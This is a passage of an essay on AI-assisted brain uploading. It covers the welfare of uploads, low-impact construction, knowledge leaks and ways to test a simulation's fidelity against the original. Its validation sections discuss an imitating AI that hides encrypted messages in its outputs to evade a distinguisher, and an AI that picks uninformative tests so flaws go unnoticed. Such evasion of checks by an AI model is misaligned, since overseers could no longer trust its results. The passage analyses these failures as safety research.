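The volunteers would presumably consent before the scan, but the upload would have to live with the decision. Bostrom and Shulman argue that nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent for work without that consent. They also think consent is not always enough, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. The operators of an upload project would similarly be tempted to choose researchers who never ask to stop.

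Withdrawing consent is difficult for an upload running at 10,000 times normal speed. An upload who asks to stop and gets a reply ten minutes later has waited 69 days in subjective time. If the operators are asleep for eight hours, the wait is about nine years. The uploads would therefore need to be able to pause themselves, and any help they need in a crisis would have to run at the same speed.

They would also be isolated. A one-second word from outside would last nearly three hours for them, so they would have only one another for ordinary company, possibly for centuries. No human has lived even 130 years, so nobody knows what several hundred years among the same fifty people would do to a healthy mind, let alone a slightly damaged one. If a human mind would break down under these conditions, a perfect simulation of it would break down too.

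Uploads running about 10,000 times faster than real time could take a year's holiday in 53 minutes of outside time, so even a project racing competitors has little excuse for overworking them. They could also slow down to talk to friends and family, or sleep through long periods.

As a further safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. An upload project could wake a copy of a researcher saved in the first week and ask whether the present version still seems like the same person. But the woken copy is another person, and switching it off after the interview comes uncomfortably close to the ten-second lives the project was trying to avoid.

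Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development should avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. They set out ten challenges that arise from trying to avoid both. Uploads are a clear case of this conflict, because cautious operators would confine them, monitor their thoughts and stop them from altering themselves, even though they were colleagues who had done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about AI systems in general, suggest that society could owe them compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and could pay it once the danger has passed. Uploads could receive this compensation only if the operators preserved them.

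### Low impact

The AI also has to build the equipment without damaging anything else. A low-impact AI would do its task while changing as little as possible outside it. Ordinary instruments would require considerable changes, since scanning fifty brains in a year would take 800,000 microscopes and 50,000 to 100,000 laboratory workers, by Binder's figures. Molecular machines could replace most of these, but machines that can build more machines may keep doing so after there are enough.

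The order in Arbital's example specifies "minimum simulation error". Taken literally, this would justify more computers, more tests and more trial brains indefinitely, because there is always a little more error to remove. It's better to set a fixed error tolerance and tell the AI to stop once it reaches that level. The users could also cap the material, energy, space and time it may use, and require it to shut down the construction machinery afterwards.

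Low impact can't apply to the whole plan, though, because the plan's purpose is to change the future of the world. A measure that counted everything the uploads later did would rule out uploading anyone. The limit has to cover the AI's methods, from the start of construction until the uploads are running, and exclude what the uploaded researchers then choose to do. This is a natural boundary, but an AI could stay within it and still produce fifty uploads who are dangerous.

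### What a partial emulation gives away

Knowledge is also a side effect, and it is harder to remove than machinery. Arbital's list of catastrophes includes a scan that reveals the brain's algorithms and is detailed enough to show synaptic vesicles, the tiny packets of chemical signal inside a synapse.

The 2026 essay against emulation research explains why this might happen long before anyone has an upload. A whole emulation needs accurate models of many kinds of cells, chemicals and learning rules, and some are much easier to get than others. Researchers will therefore have partial emulations for years before they have a whole one. Even a very accurate long-term model of one neuron, which couldn't speak or think, could be dangerous if AI developers used it to find a better way for machines to learn.

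Developers also don't need the missing parts to be human. They could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it with ordinary machine learning until it was useful. Finding a working substitute for a missing part is much easier than finding out what a human brain uses. If an upload project filled its gaps this way, each trained replacement would make the result more capable without making it more like the person.

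Some companies already want this knowledge. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the funding of one such company. One of Flourish's neuroscientists says it collects brain data to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

On the other side, Binder estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. Defenders of brain mapping add that a wiring diagram shows what a brain has learned but little about how it learns, and that tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex are already public. These points are reassuring about current research, but less so about a project that is close to succeeding, because a useful upload has to include the learning rules.

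The essay finds it implausible that one large, secret project could complete the work without leaks, because it would need many people for many years, and they would eventually leave and take what they knew with them. An AI that did the neuroscience itself would avoid much of this problem. It could finish in perhaps a year, publish nothing, show its operators only what they needed to check, and delete its intermediate results.

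A contained project avoids most of the argument about gradual leaks, but only if the AI, the operators and the computers running the uploads all stay secure until the researchers have finished. Some risks would remain even then. The AI would itself know how brains learn and might be able to use that to become more capable, which is one reason to want restrictions on self-improvement. Each finished upload would also contain the learning rules in working form, so a thief who copied one would be kidnapping a person as well as stealing the algorithm. Rivals who merely heard that the project had worked would learn that it was possible.

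## Checking the simulation against the original

Even a perfectly contained project has to find out whether its uploads are accurate. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano proposed as a standard that the simulation should be hard to tell from the original by their inputs and outputs alone.

The test needs two AIs of about equal ability. The simulator builds the model. The distinguisher sends inputs to something that is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and guesses which it is from the outputs. The simulator does well when the distinguisher guesses wrong. Generative adversarial networks are trained in a similar way, with one neural network producing fake pictures while another learns to detect them.

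The proposal works only if the distinguisher can learn to detect the differences that matter. Christiano thought a powerful AI could probably do this easily if the difference was really important, but he expected Yudkowsky to call it "way too hard to count on".

### The best possible guess

A distinguisher that guesses at random is right half the time. The highest accuracy that any distinguisher could reach is

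best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV(P, Q)

P is the probability distribution of the original's outputs, and Q is the distribution of the simulation's outputs. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose the output is one bit, a yes or a no. The researcher would say yes with probability 70% and the simulation with probability 60%, so the distance is 0.1. The best strategy is to guess "original" after a yes and "simulation" after a no. This strategy is right 70% of the time when the output comes from the original and 40% of the time when it comes from the simulation. The average is 55%, which matches the formula.

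This avoids the objection from chaos, because the simulation only has to say yes about as often as the researcher does, not on the same occasions.

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, define a similar game for any pair of agents, in which the imitator passes if the distinguisher's accuracy is at most ½ + ε. They also consider requiring the two distributions to be close in every possible situation, but this can't be tested well because the number of situations can be infinite. Letting the distinguisher choose the questions makes the problem manageable, but the result then holds only for that distinguisher. In their main version, the distinguisher is a second copy of the target. This is impossible for an upload if the scan destroys the brain, so a colleague or another AI would have to be the distinguisher instead.

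### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2016), more hopeful than usual, called the idea "a promising approach", partly because adversarial training seemed to work for neural networks, and thought that faithful simulation might have a tractable core. He also thought it very possible that a simulated human is faithful if a reasonably smart tester can't detect any expected difference in the behaviour of neural columns. But he saw several ways the test could fail.

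The AI might in effect avoid learning about inconvenient differences between the simulation and the original. If it is told to produce a simulation with no known differences, it can comply by removing the differences or by never finding them. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone. An AI that picks its own tests, and finishes sooner when they turn up nothing, has a reason to pick uninformative ones.

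A separate distinguisher that scores points for finding differences is a partial remedy, though two copies of the same AI may well share a blind spot. The users can also plant faults of known size in some of the simulations and see whether the distinguisher finds them, but a distinguisher that passes this test may still miss kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, tests methods of reconstructing brains in a similar way. Its Brain Emulation Challenge generates artificial brains whose structure the organisers know, so researchers can see where their methods go wrong.

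### What tests on small pieces can find

Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that can't run thousands of simulated people and compare them with thousands of brains in vats. He wrote that, in practice, tests on cortical columns won't detect small differences between neurons that add up to an 80% probability of schizophrenia.

Such tests can still be very sensitive to any bias they measure directly. Suppose the simulated synapses release too much of some chemical, on average by 0.01 standard deviations, or 1% of the typical variation between synapses. Even a bias this small adds up across a neuron's thousands of inputs.

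The number of independent measurements needed from each group, real and simulated, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 157,000

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the shift, so detecting a shift one tenth as large would take a hundred times as many measurements.

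Synapses in the same piece of tissue tend to resemble one another, which increases the number of columns the AI needs to measure. If two columns contain 20,000 neurons and the AI measures one synapse on each neuron, a correlation of just 0.01 between synapses raises the number of pairs of columns needed from eight to about 1,600. Matching can more than offset this increase. The AI can measure a real synapse and then its own simulation of that synapse, which cancels most of the natural variation. If the differences within matched pairs vary a tenth as much as synapses do, 785 independent matched pairs are enough.

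So a local bias can be detected if someone measures the quantity it affects. Checking 1,000 quantities, with a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, only triples the sample needed in the simple design, to about 480,000.

Testing more cortical columns won't reveal an effect that arises only in a whole brain. Two columns can't have schizophrenia, for example, and the AI could find the illness's local cause in them only if it already had some idea what to measure. Testing whole uploads would reveal the problem very quickly. If each has an 80% chance of becoming ill, the chance that three all stay well is 0.8%. But by the time the users noticed, two or three people would probably be ill.

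Researchers will still have to test the finished upload as a person. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose measuring fidelity by how closely the emulated person's performance matches the original's across a comprehensive range of skills. One of their reasons is that even rare errors in tracing neurons can add up, and enough missing connections might erase memories, as in amnesia. If the scan is destructive, researchers would have to give the original person all the tests beforehand, and more than once, because people's scores vary from day to day.

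### A distinguisher that always wins

Yudkowsky suspected that an equally smart distinguisher could always tell a simulation from the original, especially if the simulation is simple enough to run at a useful speed. A good simulation might then fail the test as badly as a poor one, so the test would not show which simulations are faithful.

The yes-or-no example shows how easily this could happen. The distinguisher is right at most 55% of the time with one answer, but it can be right more than 99.9% of the time by counting the yeses in 1,000 independent answers. A brain produces vastly more output than that. Even a slight pattern in how the computer rounds voltages would be enough for the distinguisher, even if it doesn't affect anything the person thinks or does.

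Christiano agreed that this was a big problem, and called it the more real version of the complaint that perfect simulation is impossible. He pointed out that it doesn't arise for every process. If the output is a single bit, the simulator only has to get one probability right. He also said generative adversarial networks are extremely finicky to train, partly for this reason. When the distinguisher wins every round, the simulator gets no indication of which changes are improvements.

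In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that when an AI learns a task from a person, the person should do the task in a way the AI can copy, so that the two become hard to tell apart while the work still gets done. A brain can't adapt to its simulator like this, but testers could make the outputs of both equally coarse, for example by rounding all voltages to the same precision or by counting spikes over 10 milliseconds instead of recording their exact times.

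This would probably remove many harmless giveaways, but somebody would have to decide which details are harmless, and millisecond timing matters in some circuits. Yudkowsky thought people could fix this problem, though perhaps not easily.

### Hidden messages

Christiano also worried about the converse, that even an equally smart distinguisher might not reliably tell a poor simulation from a good one. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gives an example in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*. A human always produces photos of cat drawings. The AI imitating the human does too, but hides messages in the photos. The AI passes if the distinguisher can't detect the messages.

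Encryption makes this possible. Suppose each photo contains 1,000 bits of random grain, and the AI replaces the grain with a 100-bit message, encrypted and padded to 1,000 bits using a secret 128-bit key. At most 2²²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible grain patterns can now occur. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could list them all and check each photo against the list, so it would almost never be wrong. A realistic distinguisher can't search through 2¹²⁸ keys, and if the encryption is good, it will do no better than chance. The formula for the best possible accuracy therefore doesn't predict how well a distinguisher as capable as the AI will do.

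The equivalent in an upload might be a researcher who behaves normally until they see a particular string of characters. Accidental damage is unlikely to be so well hidden. But if the AI keeps adjusting the simulation until the distinguisher no longer detects a difference, it will remove the faults that the distinguisher can detect and may leave the others in place.

Taylor proposes instead to score predicted probabilities, which she calls retrodiction. The imitator must give a probability distribution over possible answers before seeing the human's answer. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. Hiding messages now lowers the score. If an imitator moves half its probability from ordinary photos to photos with hidden messages, it halves the probability it gives to the photo the human actually produces, and loses one bit per photo.

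Retrodiction has two drawbacks. First, nobody has shown that behaviour that is easy to imitate is also easy to retrodict. Second, it is hard to tell whether a score is good in absolute terms. If humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a distinguisher will notice, because checking a solution is easy. Under retrodiction, the imitator gets a low score, which might only mean that the human is unpredictable.

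The first drawback is especially awkward for uploading. Running a brain simulation once yields one answer, not the probability of that answer. The obvious way to estimate the probability is to run the simulation many times and count how often the answer appears. If the researcher would give a particular reply one time in a million, the AI would need several million runs, and each run might be a person. Retrodiction seems much better suited to synapses and small pieces of tissue, which the AI can simulate as many times as necessary.

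### What people have checked so far

Researchers are a long way from testing an emulated person, but they have started to test models of smaller brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs, whatever happens inside it, and an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. By this definition, Yudkowsky's "faithful simulation" would have to be an emulation.

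The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it doesn't. A distinguisher that asks only about things in the diary can't tell the model from the emulation, which is a good reason to let it examine the simulated brain as well as the answers. Christiano mentioned this option but doubted it would help much.

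The field has no standard tests. The report recommends that they cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as predictions of neural activity. Its short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but that researchers have done little to validate their behaviour. There is also little data to validate them against, because nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in a worm.

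One of the better-tested models is of a fruit fly brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 very simple neurons, using the fly's wiring diagram and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. As a control, they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, and the motor neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100. If it had fired just as often in the shuffled model, its firing would not have been evidence that the original model was accurate.

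They also used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the mouthparts extend, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no" would have been right for 87%, so a fairer summary is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that cause extension and wrongly included one that doesn't.

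A distinguisher would still tell this model from a fly instantly. Its neurons are silent unless something activates them, so inhibiting them has no effect when the brain is at rest. The team suspected that this caused one of the wrong predictions. They traced another to a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out. The model is still useful for predicting which neurons control feeding.

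At the other extreme, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex in November 2025. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron is divided into many compartments, with ions flowing through them. The announcement describes a cortex at rest and reports no comparison with the behaviour of a living mouse. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because the model lacks a body and the rest of the brain. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the simulation "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

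The mouse model is far more detailed than the fly model, but there is much less evidence that it behaves like the original. So far, it has been easier to scale up the detail of simulations than to show that they are accurate.

### Copies made from behaviour alone

Language models now let researchers run something like Christiano's test on copies of particular people, without brain data. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of one co-author from ten years of messages. The co-author's friends and colleagues chatted with the copy and the real person at the same time, for up to ten minutes, and then said which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the copy competed against friends pretending to be the co-author, and the judges chose the copy seven times.

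The judges were right in 65% of the 20 rounds, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Reliably telling 65% from chance would take about 85 rounds, and detecting a judge who is right 51% of the time would take nearly 20,000. The rules also made the copy harder to detect. Players had to discuss topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize money for asking unrelated personal questions, the kind a friend would want to ask.

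The choice of judge matters a great deal. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also used ten years of one volunteer's messages, but had people rank written answers from the volunteer and several copies. Seven acquaintances most often ranked the volunteer's answers first. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, preferred some of the copies to the real person, so a test judged by strangers alone would have passed those copies. The copies used a small language model, so better ones are surely possible.

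Average accuracy can mislead in a similar way. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. These copies scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the copies' answers and the real people's averaged 0.20. Most of the apparent success came from predicting how people in general answer, and an upload that was accurate only in that sense could seem human without matching the person it was meant to copy.

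*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) goes further and proposes imitation learning as a route to uploading. An AI would learn to predict a person's actions with the help of recordings from their brain. Recent recordings could let the AI read off a decision the person had already made, so training would use progressively older recordings. The hope is that simulating the person will eventually be the easiest way to predict them.

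The proposal acknowledges that the AI might instead become something cleverer than the person, which predicts them without being like them. To reduce that risk, it would train the AI from scratch rather than start from a large language model. The main obstacle it identifies is generalization, since an AI that has learned to act like someone in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. Behavioural tests are weak evidence that it will, because the AI has been trained to pass them. The recordings would also come from ordinary life, which is very different from centuries as an upload.
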